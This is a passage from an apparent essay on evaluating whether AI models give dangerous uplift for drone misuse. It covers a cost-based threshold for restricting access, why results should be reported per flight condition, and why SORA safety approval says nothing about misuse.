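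False alarms have costs too, because restricting a model could take useful software away from a search and rescue team. Let p be the probability that the uplift is dangerous, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Restricting access has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should recommend restrictions once p exceeds 10%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The hard part is agreeing on how bad each error is, which no simulation can determine.

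### Users choose their own conditions

A car manufacturer declares where and when its car may drive, and the authority approves a particular type of vehicle with identified software. Someone misusing a drone declares no such limits and can choose the aircraft, wait for a calm day and switch to a newer AI model. If a program succeeds 90% of the time in still air and 10% in strong wind, it averages 50% over equal numbers of calm and windy flights, but a user who waits for still air can get 90%. An evaluator should therefore report results for each condition, as Anthropic did for its nine vehicle settings.

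SORA approval provides no evidence about misuse, because the method covers only the risk of deaths from accidents, not security or privacy. A drone that unlawfully follows someone without endangering anyone could, in principle, meet all 17 safety objectives.

Regulators need simulation because the failures they worry about are too rare to measure on the road. An uplift study, however, may compare success rates as high as 30% and 60%, and an affordable number of real flights can reveal a difference that large.
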